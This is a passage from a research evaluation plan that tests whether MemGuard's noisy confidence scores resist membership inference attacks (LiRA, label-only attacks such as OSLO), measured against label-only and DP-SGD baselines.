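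3. Adapt LiRA to the noise. MemGuard changes some vectors and releases others untouched, so the converted confidence values may form two clusters, which one bell curve would fit badly. The attack should also use the other scores, since noise can leave traces there.
4. Run label-only attacks on the same records, including some that send many altered copies and some, such as OSLO, that send only one.
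5. Set thresholds on shadow models. Report the true positive rate for canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with its margin of error, and the precision for several shares of members.
6. Repeat the test on the same model returning only labels, and on a DP-SGD model with the same accuracy on new records.

The noise is effective if attackers who see the noisy scores do no better than attackers who see only the labels. The scores must also be more useful to ordinary users than a label alone, or the owner could stop returning them. To protect the training data as a whole, the defended model should expose no more canaries than the DP-SGD model does. MemGuard might meet the first standard with a large distortion budget, but on an overfitted model, its labels alone would probably expose more canaries than the DP-SGD model does.
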